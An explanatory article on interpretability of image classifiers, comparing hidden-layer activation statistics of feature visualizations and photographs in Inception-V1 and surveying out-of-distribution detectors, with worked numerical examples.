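# Do generated images activate a vision network the way real images do? Comparing hidden-layer statistics to test feature visualizations

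## What a feature visualization claims, and why natural activations matter

A feature visualization is an image that a computer synthesizes to show what one part of a neural network responds to. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have used the method mostly on networks that classify photographs. To see what such a network has learned about bell peppers, for example, they can generate an image that raises the bell-pepper score as far as possible. How well the image explains what the network has learned depends on whether the network processes it roughly as it processes photographs of peppers. Researchers can check this by feeding both kinds of image through the network and comparing the intermediate values it computes.

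### Layers, units and activations

An image network takes the pixel values of a picture and computes a score for each of a fixed set of categories. It does this in stages called layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained a fairly plain eight-layer network on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures in 1,000 classes. The last layer outputs one score per class, and the layers before it are the hidden layers.

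A unit is one element of a layer, and its activation is what it outputs for a given image. In the first five layers of this network, a unit is a channel, a small filter that the network applies at every position of the image. Its activation is a map of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. In the last three layers, a unit is a neuron and its activation is a single number. A layer's activation vector lists all of the layer's activations for one image.

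Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, introduced GoogLeNet, or Inception-V1, a 22-layer network that much of the later research has dissected. Each of its hidden units takes a weighted sum of units in the previous layer and replaces a negative result with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network's scores fit the labels, and the weights then stay fixed. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced many of these weighted sums by hand. They found units for edges and curves in the early layers and for features such as floppy ears and wheels in later ones. A dog-head unit, for example, takes input from units for eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

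A unit in the last layer might score pictures for the class "cat". (ImageNet divides cats into several classes, so a single cat unit is a simplification.) When a photograph of a cat goes in, early units respond to the outline of the ears and the edges of the stripes, later units respond to ears, paws and whiskers, and the cat unit adds up these responses into a high score.

### Activation maximization

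An obvious way to learn what the cat unit responds to is to run many photographs through the network and keep the ones with the highest activations. But a photograph also includes an object's surroundings, which may or may not affect the activation. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a neuron that activates highly for a picture of a lawn mower on grass. We can't tell from the photograph alone whether the grass matters, and the collection may lack the pictures that would answer that question.

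Activation maximization instead makes the picture from scratch. It holds the network's weights fixed and changes the image, the reverse of training. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues named the procedure in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) and tried it on networks trained on handwritten digits and small patches of natural images. Simonyan and his co-authors were, as far as they knew, the first to apply it to classifiers trained on ImageNet. For the cat unit, the procedure works as follows.

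1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and read off the cat unit's activation.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives, for every colour value of every pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that value went up slightly. For a colour image of 227 by 227 pixels this is a list of about 155,000 numbers.
4. Move every colour value a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and return to step 2.

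If x is the image, a(x) the activation of the chosen unit and ε the size of the step, each round replaces the image like this:

x ← x + ε · ∂a(x)/∂x

The loop ends after a set number of rounds or when the activation stops rising. Erhan and his co-authors also rescaled the image after every step so that its overall magnitude matched the average of real examples. Without some such limit, the loop could often raise the activation just by making the pixel values larger. The target can also be a channel in a hidden layer, or several units at once. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) maximizes the summed activation of the units that contributed to a decision. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) runs the same loop for 1,000 rounds per image on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer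 type of network without convolutional filters.

A visualization of a class unit can maximize either the unit's raw score or the class probability. Classifiers usually convert raw scores into probabilities that sum to one by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. The probability of "cat" therefore rises when the cat score goes up, but also when the scores for dogs and foxes go down. Simonyan and colleagues maximized the raw score for this reason, and reported poorer pictures when they tried the probability. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better pictures from raw scores, but suggest another possible reason, that probabilities might simply be harder to optimize. However, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, note that an image that maximizes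 the raw score for "hartebeest" is likely to activate the "impala" unit strongly as well, since the two antelopes look alike, so the image may not show what distinguishes the hartebeest unit.

If run exactly as described above, the loop tends to produce fine, high-frequency noise that looks like nothing recognizable but still activates the unit strongly. Part of the cause seems to be operations that shrink the maps between layers by skipping or merging positions, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say they do not fully understand the effect.

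Regularization is the general name for the remedies. The simplest subtracts a penalty, so that the loop maximizes

a(x) − λR(x)

where R(x) measures something undesirable about the image, such as the total difference between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets how heavily it counts. Another remedy is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random before each step, which favours patterns that still activate the unit after they have moved. The standard recipe in *Feature Visualization* runs for 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes of scale of up to 5 percent. It also adjusts the strengths of the waves that make up the image, in place of the individual pixels, which reduces the noise further.

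These remedies act on the picture. The formula contains the activation of one unit and a penalty on pixels, but no term for the layers in between, so the hidden units can take any values that make the target unit's activation high.

### The claim about photographs

Erhan and his co-authors hoped only that the pattern that activates a unit most "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". Olah and colleagues later claimed more. Writing about units that detect curves, they argue that visualization establishes a causal link, because everything in the finished image is there to make the unit's activation higher. A photograph doesn't establish that link, since the grass under a lawn mower may just happen to be there.

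The argument is sound, but it concerns the synthesized image. Using that image to explain how the network processes photographs requires a further assumption, which Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) spell out in *Don't trust your eyes*. If a cat visualization explains how the network processes cats, it should show typical cat features and activate much the same hidden units as cat photographs do on the way to the cat unit. If it takes a different path through the network, it explains only that path and not how the network processes cat photographs. They tested for this similarity in hidden-unit activation layer by layer in Inception-V1, and the visualizations they tested failed over most of the network.

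An invented example shows how an image could activate the cat unit by another path. Suppose the cat unit adds up three times the activation of an ear unit, three times that of a whisker unit, and once that of a unit for fine stripes. A photograph of a tabby gives these units activations of 2, 2 and 1, for a cat score of 13. An image filled with stripes gives 0, 0 and 20, for a score of 20, so it is the better solution for activation maximization. The striped image does show something that drives the cat unit, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network recognizes cats in photographs by their stripes, because stripes supplied only 1 of the photograph's 13 points. This difference is visible in the activation vectors, (2, 2, 1) and (0, 0, 20), but not in the cat score alone.

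The vectors need not be identical. Even two photographs of cats produce different activations, and a visualization lacks the background of a photograph, such as a sofa or lawn. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in low-level features, but they expect agreement in the middle and later layers, where units respond to parts of objects and to more complex concepts.

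They also treat the check as necessary but not sufficient. Failing it is evidence against a visualization, but passing it does not establish that the visualization can be trusted. One reason is that a single image may show only some of what a unit responds to. Inception-V1 has a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A visualization of that unit might show only a cat face and pass through the hidden layers exactly as a photograph of a cat face would, but a person looking at it would not learn that the unit also responds to cars.

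### Three questions to keep apart

People who call a visualization "natural" or "good" may mean any of the following:

- Does the image look natural to people?
- Does it activate the target unit?
- Does it produce natural activations, meaning activations like those of photographs, in the layers before that unit?

An image can activate its target without being recognizable. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced images resembling television static that an ImageNet classifier assigned to familiar classes with more than 99 percent confidence. In later work with an image generator, Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly a visualization activated its unit and how recognizable it was.

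A high activation is weak evidence that an image activates the rest of the network the way real images do. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes an image optimized for the face-selective region in a model that predicts brain responses. The predicted response to this image was about four times as high as the response to a photographed face. The paper cautions that this does not mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense. The optimizer had found an image that drives the same tuning more strongly than photographs can. An activation far above anything photographs produce is, if anything, a reason to suspect that activations in earlier layers are unusual as well.

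A natural appearance also doesn't show that an image activates the network the way a real photograph does. If the loop starts from a photograph of a school bus instead of from noise, it can change the picture so slightly that it still looks like the same bus while the network labels it "ostrich". Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. Somewhere between the pixels and the scores, its activations must differ from those of the original photograph, but a person can't see where by looking at the picture.

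Comparing hidden-layer statistics tests only whether a generated image activates the network the way real images do. An image could closely match the statistics of real images and still look like nonsense to people, or it could match them poorly despite looking perfect.

### Images made with and without the network

Here, a generated image means any synthesized image, but what we can learn by comparing one with photographs depends on how it was made. Activation maximization optimizes an image using the gradient of the network under study at every step, so it can find and amplify that network's quirks. If the resulting activations look unnatural, the optimization process is the first explanation to check.

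An independent generator never uses that gradient. A text-to-image model, for instance, draws a picture from a written description such as "a cat on a sofa", without using Inception-V1. It therefore can't exploit the cat unit, but its picture may not activate the unit strongly either. Unnatural activations would suggest that the generator's pictures differ from photographs in some way, perhaps one too subtle for people to notice.

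Some methods fall in between. Nguyen and colleagues took a generator network that turns a list of numbers, its code, into a realistic picture, and ran activation maximization on the code instead of on the pixels. The generator restricts the search to pictures it can produce, but the gradient still comes from the network under study, so the result belongs with the optimized images. They had trained the generator to reconstruct photographs from the hidden activations of one classifier, CaffeNet, so it was not fully independent, and the pictures were best when CaffeNet was also the network they visualized. Such a generator makes visualizations look far more like photographs, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert point out that it may be unclear which parts of the picture came from the network under study and which from the generator.

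## The statistics that can be compared

A hidden layer can output a hundred thousand numbers for a single image. To compare generated images with photographs, researchers have to reduce these numbers to a score, and every score loses some information. Scores for one unit at a time are easy to interpret, but they don't measure how units vary together. Measuring that as well takes more images, and the result depends on more choices by the researchers.

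### One unit

Take one unit and record its activation on a set of photographs and on a set of generated images. (If the unit is a channel, average its map first, so that each image gives one number.) Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, made this comparison to grade written descriptions of units. A text-to-image model draws pictures from the description, and if the description is right, the unit should respond more strongly to them than to photographs of random other things. One of their scores is the standardized mean activation difference:

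MAD = (mean over generated images − mean over photographs) / (standard deviation over photographs)

A MAD of 2 means that the average generated image activates the unit two standard deviations more than the average photograph does. The score has no upper limit, so a few extreme images can dominate it. Their other score, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), depends only on order. Pair every generated image with every photograph, and

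AUC = (pairs in which the generated image has the higher activation) / (all pairs)

An AUC of 1 means that every generated image activates the unit more than every photograph does, and 0.5 is chance level. Once the AUC reaches 1, further increases in activation don't change it, but they still raise the MAD. Many units output exactly zero for many images, so ties need a rule. The usual convention counts a tie as half a win, but the formula in *CoSy* counts it as zero.

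Both scores can miss a change in spread. If a unit's activation is 0 on half the photographs and 10 on the other half, and always 5 on the generated images, the MAD is 0 and the AUC is 0.5.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is for paired images, such as a photograph and a generated copy of it. For each pair, subtract the unit's activation on the photograph from its activation on the copy. Drop the pairs with no difference and rank the rest by size, ignoring the sign. W₊ is the sum of the ranks of the positive differences and W₋ the sum for the negative ones. If the copies activate the unit neither more nor less than the photographs do, the two sums should be about equal, and the test gives the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance. The rank-biserial effect size expresses the gap on a scale from −1 to 1:

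r = (W₊ − W₋) / (W₊ + W₋)

Suppose five pairs differ by 3, 1, −2, 4 and 5. Then W₊ is 13, W₋ is 2 and r is 0.73, which is a large effect, but the p-value of 0.19 is not significant because there are so few pairs. With 10,000 pairs, an r of 0.05 would give a p-value below 0.0001. A significant result from a large collection of images may therefore reflect a difference too small to matter, so the effect size is a better guide than the p-value to whether the difference matters.

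None of these scores registers what the other units do, which is what set the striped image apart from the photograph of the tabby.

### Two activation vectors

To compare a whole layer's response to two images, take their activation vectors u and v and compute the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σuᵢ² · √Σvᵢ²)

The Pearson correlation uses the same formula after subtracting each vector's mean from it. The Spearman correlation replaces each activation with its rank within its vector and then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so the largest activation has the same effect however large it is.

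Cosine similarity, Pearson correlation and Spearman correlation can disagree. For the tabby photograph, with activations (2, 2, 1), and the striped image, with (0, 0, 20), the cosine is 0.33 while both correlations are −1. The cosine can't be negative when a network sets negative activations to zero, so even vectors with opposite patterns may look mildly similar. This example is extreme because it has only three units. In a real network, Geirhos and colleagues used the Spearman correlation and got the same results with the other two measures.

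None of the three measures depends on the overall strength of the activations. The vectors (2, 2, 1) and (20, 20, 10) have a similarity of exactly 1 on each, so a visualization that activates every unit ten times as strongly as a photograph does would count as a perfect match. This is a serious omission for images made by activation maximization, and a reason to report a measure of strength, such as the MAD, alongside the correlation.

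Units that respond to nearly everything also raise the correlation between any two images. A unit that detects edges, for example, will be active for cats, airplanes and pizzas. We therefore can't interpret a correlation of 0.4 between a cat visualization and a cat photograph until we know the correlation between images of a cat and a pizza.

### The values within one channel

Two images can differ in how the values in a channel's map are distributed even when the averages agree. The first things to compare are the mean and the variance. But when Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, a method for producing feature visualizations, looked at the distributions in real channels, they found that these do not consistently follow a bell curve or any other standard shape, so the mean and variance may not describe them well. They compare the values directly. Sort the m values in each of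 the two maps from smallest to largest, and take the average squared difference between values of the same rank:

W² = (1/m) Σ (g₍ᵢ₎ − n₍ᵢ₎)²

Here g₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value for the generated image, and n₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value for the photograph. W² is the squared one-dimensional Wasserstein distance, the smallest average squared shift that turns one set of values into the other.

In a channel with three positions, the values 0, 3, 3 and the values 1, 1, 4 both have a mean of 2 and a variance of 2. Matched by rank, they differ by 1, 2 and 1, so W² is (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2. The sorted comparison therefore detects a difference that the mean and variance do not show.

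Sorting discards position, so the maps (0, 3, 3) and (3, 3, 0) are at distance 0. A picture with two eyes in opposite corners could therefore match a photograph of a face perfectly on an eye channel. The calculation also handles each channel separately, so it doesn't measure whether the eye channel and the fur channel respond to the same animal.

### Units that vary together

Suppose two units are each 0 on half of the photographs and half of the generated images, and 1 on the rest. On photographs the two units always match, so the activation vector is either (0, 0) or (1, 1). On generated images they always differ, so the vector is either (0, 1) or (1, 0). The two sets of images therefore have no activation vectors in common. Yet each unit on its own has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25 on both sets, and the sorted-value distance between the sets is 0.

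The covariance exposes the difference. For units a and b it is

cov(a, b) = mean of (a · b) − (mean of a) · (mean of b)

The product a · b is 1 for half of the photographs, so the covariance is 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25. The product is always 0 for generated images, so the covariance is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. A covariance matrix, written Σ, lists the covariance of every pair of units in a layer, with each unit's variance on the diagonal.

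A Gram matrix is a close relative that can be computed from a single image. Write the layer's output as a table F with one row per channel and one column per position in the image. Then

G = F Fᵀ

Each entry of G is the product of two channels' activations at each position, summed over all positions. It is large if the two channels are strongly active in the same places, regardless of where in the image those places are. Gram matrices therefore capture texture, which is why programs that repaint a photograph in the style of a painting use them. Unlike a covariance matrix, a Gram matrix is computed without subtracting the means, so it also changes when activations become stronger overall.

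To turn two means and two covariance matrices into one distance between sets of images, researchers use the Fréchet distance. With μ for a vector of means, and N and G for the natural and generated sets, its square is

d² = ‖μ_N − μ_G‖² + Tr(Σ_N + Σ_G − 2(Σ_N Σ_G)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. In the two-unit example the means agree, so the first term is 0. The covariance matrices are

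Σ_N = [0.25, 0.25; 0.25, 0.25] and Σ_G = [0.25, −0.25; −0.25, 0.25]

The product of the two covariance matrices is zero, because the photographs vary only along the diagonal where both units' activations increase together, and the generated images vary only along the diagonal where one increases as the other decreases. That leaves the sum of the four variances, so d² = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If both sets had the same covariance matrix, the square-root term would cancel the variances and d² would be 0.

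The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) applies this formula to the activations of one particular Inception network. It is the standard score for image generators, despite some known faults. Because FID always uses that network, a good score does not show that another network a researcher wants to explain responds naturally to the same images.

The formula uses only means and covariances, so it gives 0 for the values 0, 3, 3 and 1, 1, 4 above. It also misses patterns that involve more than two units. Suppose that, of three units, an even number fire on every photograph and an odd number on every generated image, with each of the four possible combinations equally common. Each unit then fires on half the images in both sets, and any two units are uncorrelated, so d² is 0 even though, as in the first example, the two sets have no vector in common.

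Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such patterns. It starts from a kernel k, a function that gives the similarity of two activation vectors, and checks whether vectors are more similar within the sets than between them:

MMD² = mean k(n, n′) + mean k(g, g′) − 2 · mean k(n, g)

where n and n′ are vectors from photographs and g and g′ vectors from generated images. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how close two vectors must be to count as similar. With σ = 1, the average similarity in the two-unit example is 0.684 within each set and 0.607 between them, so MMD² is 0.155. For the three units it is 0.03, small but above zero. The result depends on the kernel, however. If k is simply the product Σ xᵢyᵢ, MMD² reduces to the squared difference between the means, which is 0 in both examples.

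The Mahalanobis distance serves for one image against a set. If x is the image's activation vector, its squared distance is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which photographs vary little, so a small deviation there counts as much as a large one elsewhere. If the units in the two-unit example agree on 95 percent of photographs instead of all of them, (1, 1) and (1, 0) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but D² is about 1 for (1, 1) and 20 for (1, 0).

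### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is usually a tool for comparing two networks on the same images. Let X be a table with one row per photograph and one column per unit, and Y the same table for the generated images, each column having a mean of zero. The linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1. The calculation multiplies row 1 of X by row 1 of Y, row 2 by row 2, and so on, so each generated image must have its own natural counterpart. This suits a photograph and its generated copy. It does not suit a hundred cat photographs and a hundred unrelated cat visualizations, because the order of the rows would be arbitrary and shuffling them would change the result.

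Even with proper pairs, CKA is high if images that are similar to each other in one set have counterparts that are similar to each other in the other set, regardless of which units produce the similarity. In the two-unit example, suppose that every photograph with activations (0, 0) has a copy with (0, 1), and every photograph with (1, 1) has a copy with (1, 0). CKA is then exactly 1, although no copy produces the same activations as its original. Ignoring which units produce the similarity is useful when comparing two networks whose units have no common order, but within one network it can hide the difference that the comparison is meant to find. CKA should therefore only supplement a measure that compares activations unit by unit.

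### Choices that change the answer

The same images can pass or fail depending on how a researcher sets up the comparison. The choice of layer probably matters most. An image may have odd textures and still activate the object-part units normally, or the reverse. Activation maximization also constrains layers close to the target unit more, because it pushes their activations towards whatever makes that unit respond. A result for one layer is therefore no evidence about the others.

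The researcher must next decide whether to pool the values in each channel's map. A layer with 512 channels of 14 by 14 positions outputs 100,352 numbers, and averaging each map leaves 512. Averaging makes the calculation manageable and removes the effect of where an object is in the picture. But a map with the values (0, 0, 0, 8) and one with (2, 2, 2, 2) both average to 2, so one strong response looks the same as a weak response everywhere. If the researcher compares position by position instead, two photographs of the same cat may appear unlike each other because the cat is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Sorted values and Gram matrices drop absolute position but keep some of the information that averaging loses.

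What counts as a good score depends on the reference set. Kopf and colleagues compare generated images with photographs of other things, so they hope for a high AUC. If the reference photographs are of the same class, an image that activates the unit the way a photograph does should have an AUC near 0.5. A hidden unit has no corresponding class, so Görgün and colleagues use the patches of training photographs that activate the unit most. This is reasonable, but a unit that responds to both cat faces and car fronts will have a reference set with two clusters. The mean then lies between the clusters, where there are no photographs, and a good cat-face image would look like an outlier.

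The number of images matters most for the joint statistics. For 2,048 pooled units, a covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries. The ImageNet validation set has 50 photographs per class, and 50 images can vary in at most 49 directions, so their covariance matrix has no inverse and the Mahalanobis distance is undefined without some correction. Small samples also inflate distances. If two random samples of n photographs come from the same source and each unit has a variance of 1, the squared difference between their mean vectors averages 2 × 2,048 / n, which is about 82 for 50 images and 0.8 for 5,000, though the true difference is zero. One version of MMD corrects for this by leaving out each image's similarity to itself. A Fréchet distance requires many visualizations, because a single one has no covariance across images.

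For these reasons, a score needs a baseline that compares natural images with each other, using the same layer, pooling and number of images. For a distance between sets, one can split the photographs in half and measure the distance between the halves. For similarities between pairs of images, two baselines are useful: pairs of photographs from the same class and pairs from different classes. Geirhos and colleagues rescale their scores so that the same-class baseline becomes 1 and the different-class baseline becomes 0. It also helps to know how widely the baseline varies, because a visualization may be less similar to cat photographs than the average cat photograph is, yet more similar than many of them are.

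### Scoring a single image: out-of-distribution detectors

Researchers developed many of these statistics for out-of-distribution detection. A classifier trained on animals will label a photograph of a teapot as some animal, often with high confidence, and an out-of-distribution detector is supposed to flag that photograph. Several such detectors check whether an image's hidden activations look like those of the training images, so in principle they could also be applied to a feature visualization.

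Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, based theirs on the Mahalanobis distance. They average each channel to one number and compute a mean vector μ_c for every class c from the training images. A covariance matrix for each class would need too much data in many cases, and they use one matrix Σ for all classes, computed from the deviations of every image from its own class mean. If f(x) is the activation vector of a new image, its score is

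M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class, so a low score marks an outlier. The method also computes the score at several layers and adds the results using learned weights. It changes the image slightly in the direction that raises its score, which separated ordinary images from outliers better in the paper's experiments.

Researchers usually test a detector by setting the threshold so that 95 percent of ordinary test images pass, then counting how many outliers it catches. Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They used photographs of house numbers as outliers. A detector based on the classifier's highest class probability caught 32 percent of them. One based on the plain Mahalanobis score caught 55 percent, and adding the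 nudge and the combination of layers raised this to 96 percent.

The method also detected adversarial examples, so hidden-layer statistics can evidently be used to identify a manipulated image even when it looks normal. For one strong attack on the same kind of network, the method reached an AUC of 95.8 percent, compared with 82.2 percent for the best earlier method.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2019) uses an idea very close to the check on feature visualizations. If the network labels an image "dog" but the intermediate activations are unlike those of other dog images, the network has reached that label in an unusual way.

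1. Compute the Gram matrix of every layer for every training image. Also compute higher-order versions, Gᵖ = (Fᵖ (Fᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/p), which raise each activation to the power p, up to 10, before multiplying and so give more weight to strong activations.
2. For each class, record the minimum and maximum of every entry over the training images that the network assigns to that class.
3. For a new image, look up the ranges for its predicted class. An entry inside its range counts as 0. An entry outside counts as the amount by which it misses the nearest limit, divided by the size of that limit.
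4. Add up these deviations in each layer, divide by the layer's average deviation on held-out ordinary images, and sum over the layers.

A high total marks an outlier. The method needs no examples of outliers, whereas Lee and colleagues, in their main experiments, tuned their detector on a thousand outliers of the kind it would be tested on. They also reported results for a version tuned only on adversarial examples. The table shows the percentage of outliers detected, using results from both papers for the same ResNet models.

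| Trained on | Outliers | Highest class probability | Mahalanobis, tuned on outliers | Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial examples | Gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | LSUN (scenes) | 18.8 | 90.9 | 56.6 | 96.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet (objects) | 20.4 | 90.9 | 70.3 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN (house numbers) | 20.3 | 91.9 | 41.9 | 80.8 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 (objects) | 78.3 | 98.4 | 94.1 | 85.8 |

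Sastry and Oore reported that the Gram score beat its competitors in 15 of 24 combinations of network, training set and outliers, and matched them in 6. It did poorly when the outliers resembled the training images, as with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both collections of small photographs of objects. They also found that, in every combination, the lower layers separated outliers from ordinary images much better than the higher layers did. Lee and colleagues likewise found that low-level features often worked better than the final ones. This matters for visualizations because a good one may be allowed to differ from real images in its low-level features, and a detector that adds up all layers could reject it for those differences alone.

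### What later tests found

These results come from small images and from outliers that were mostly easy to recognize. On larger networks and images, the Mahalanobis score was erratic. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two accurate ImageNet transformer classifiers on a difficult set of outliers. At the usual threshold, the score missed 31 percent of the outliers with one network and 58 percent with the other, although the second was the better classifier.

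They trace the problem to the formula's assumption that the activation vectors of each class form a bell-shaped cloud, with the same shape for every class. In the networks where the score did badly, the clouds had much heavier tails and their shapes differed between classes. The length of the activation vector, which is in effect the overall strength of the response, also varied far more than the formula allows for, so the score largely tracked strength. It accepted images that activated the network only weakly as ordinary, often including plain black or single-colour images. Activation maximization tends to produce strong activations, so this score might well reject a visualization because its activations are too strong, whatever their pattern.

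Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide each activation vector by its length before computing anything, which improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet models. The gain depends on the network. In ImageNet tests reported in *MahaVar* (2026), it raised the average AUC from 66.5 to 87.1 percent for a ResNet-50 but only from 87.1 to 88.3 percent for the transformer Swin-B. For visualizations, however, dividing by the length removes the evidence that the activations are abnormally strong. Reporting the length separately would keep it.

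Results vary as much between kinds of images. On a brain-scan benchmark in *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), the Mahalanobis score that combines several layers came first, with an average AUC of 99.5 percent even on the outliers closest to the training scans. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) photographed millions of small objects, such as grains and nuts, in an industrial sorting machine and tested 22 detectors on the images. They concluded that reliable detection remains unsolved, even for outliers that look nothing like the training images.

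*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) may be the hardest test so far. Its outliers are 655 photographs, found by searching the ImageNet validation set for labelling errors, that show things belonging to none of the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a small fish) labelled "electric ray". These outliers come from the same collection as the ordinary images. Other benchmarks take theirs from separate collections, which may differ from ImageNet in ways unrelated to the objects shown, and a detector's results can depend on those differences. Versions of the Mahalanobis score were the best of the 21 detectors tested for six of eight classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. The Gram score was not tested. The best combination of classifier and detector still missed 64 percent of the outliers, and with a ResNet-50 the figure was 80 percent.

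Passing such a detector is therefore weak evidence that an image is natural. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem lies in what a classifier learns, which is only the features it needs to separate its own classes, rather than in the detectors' formulas. They trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Because it had never needed to distinguish dogs from cats, the two produced largely overlapping activations, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the training classes with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. In their view, these detectors test whether an image has unusual activations rather than whether it comes from a different source.

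For feature visualizations, however, the question about activations is the right one. Visualizations are easy to tell apart from photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues trained a small classifier that did so with 99.49 percent accuracy. But if the network under study can't distinguish dogs from cats, a dog-like image may still fairly illustrate what its cat unit responds to.

Another of their objections does apply to visualizations. A layer's activations can vary in hundreds or thousands of directions, and only some of them matter for a given comparison. When Li and colleagues kept only the most informative directions, the AUC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the outliers to find those directions, and directions that helped with one set of outliers made detection worse on others. Similarly, a visualization of the cat unit may differ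 from photographs mainly in units that barely affect the cat unit, or match them everywhere except in the few units that it depends on. To address this, Görgün and colleagues multiply each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the target unit before they compare distributions, so that grass behind a bird has little effect on the comparison when the target unit detects beaks.

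## Layer-by-layer similarity in Inception-V1: the check that visualizations failed

Geirhos and colleagues based their check on the expectation that two images of the same class should produce more similar activations than images of unrelated things. For example, in a network with units for paws and ears, two photographs of cats should produce more similar activations than a cat and an airplane do. In most layers of Inception-V1, the visualizations they tested produced activations no more similar to those of photographs from their own class than photographs of unrelated things do.

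### How the check works

Geirhos and colleagues visualized units in the last layer. Each of these units scores one class, so researchers know what it is supposed to respond to. For a hidden unit, they would first have to work out what it responds to, and a mistake would put the wrong photographs in the reference set.

1. Pick ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random and make ten visualizations of each class unit, using the method from *Feature Visualization* with 512 optimization steps per image.
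2. Take the validation photographs of the ten classes and discard those that the network misclassifies. A cat photograph that the network labels "fox" is not an example of what the cat unit responds to.
3. Feed all the images through the network and record the activation vector at each of 138 layers and sub-layers. A sub-layer is one operation inside a layer, such as the weighted sum before the network replaces negative results with zero.
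4. At each of these points, compute the Spearman correlation between two photographs of the same class, between two photographs of different classes, and between a photograph and a visualization of the same class. Repeat for many pairs and average each kind.
5. Convert the averages into a normalized similarity:

similarity = (visualization − other-class) / (same-class − other-class)

The result is 1 at the same-class baseline and 0 at the other-class baseline.

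One Spearman correlation on the largest of the 138 activation vectors, which has 802,816 entries, took about a third of a second. Comparing all validation photographs from different classes in every layer would have required about 172 billion correlations and about 1,800 years. Even with ten classes, Geirhos and colleagues computed only every 10th same-class pair, every 100th different-class pair and every 5th pair of a photograph and a visualization. With 50 validation photographs per class, that leaves at most 100 photograph-visualization pairs for each class and layer, which is probably enough for a stable average. Cosine similarity is much faster to compute, so they could use every pair, and the result was the same.

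They left out the very few layers where the two baselines differed by less than 0.01, because dividing by such a small difference would turn noise into large swings in the score. Even with baselines of 0.40 and 0.42, a visualization with a correlation of 0.41 scores 0.5 and one with 0.40 scores 0, although the two are almost equally similar to the photographs.

Finally, they smoothed the curve of similarity across the network by averaging over a moving window of seven layers. A single layer with a score of 0.7 between layers with scores of 0 would appear as a bump 0.1 high and seven layers wide. The curve therefore describes broad regions of the network rather than individual layers. The published curve also averages over the ten classes, so it could hide a class whose visualizations scored well.

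### An example with five units

Suppose a layer has only five units, and take one photograph, cat A, as the reference. Its activations are (4, 3, 2, 1, 0).

| Image | Activations | Spearman correlation with cat A |
|---|---|---|
| Cat B | (3, 4, 2, 1, 0) | 0.9 |
| Airplane | (1, 3, 4, 0, 2) | 0.1 |
| Visualization | (10, 40, 30, 20, 0) | 0.4 |
| Cat A, ten times as strong | (40, 30, 20, 10, 0) | 1.0 |

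To get the 0.4, rank the activations within each image, with 5 for the strongest. Cat A has the ranks 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and the visualization has 2, 5, 4, 3, 1. The squared differences are 9, 1, 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 12. For n units without ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 minus six times this sum divided by n(n² − 1), so here it is 1 − 72/120 = 0.4. The normalized similarity is then

(0.4 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.375

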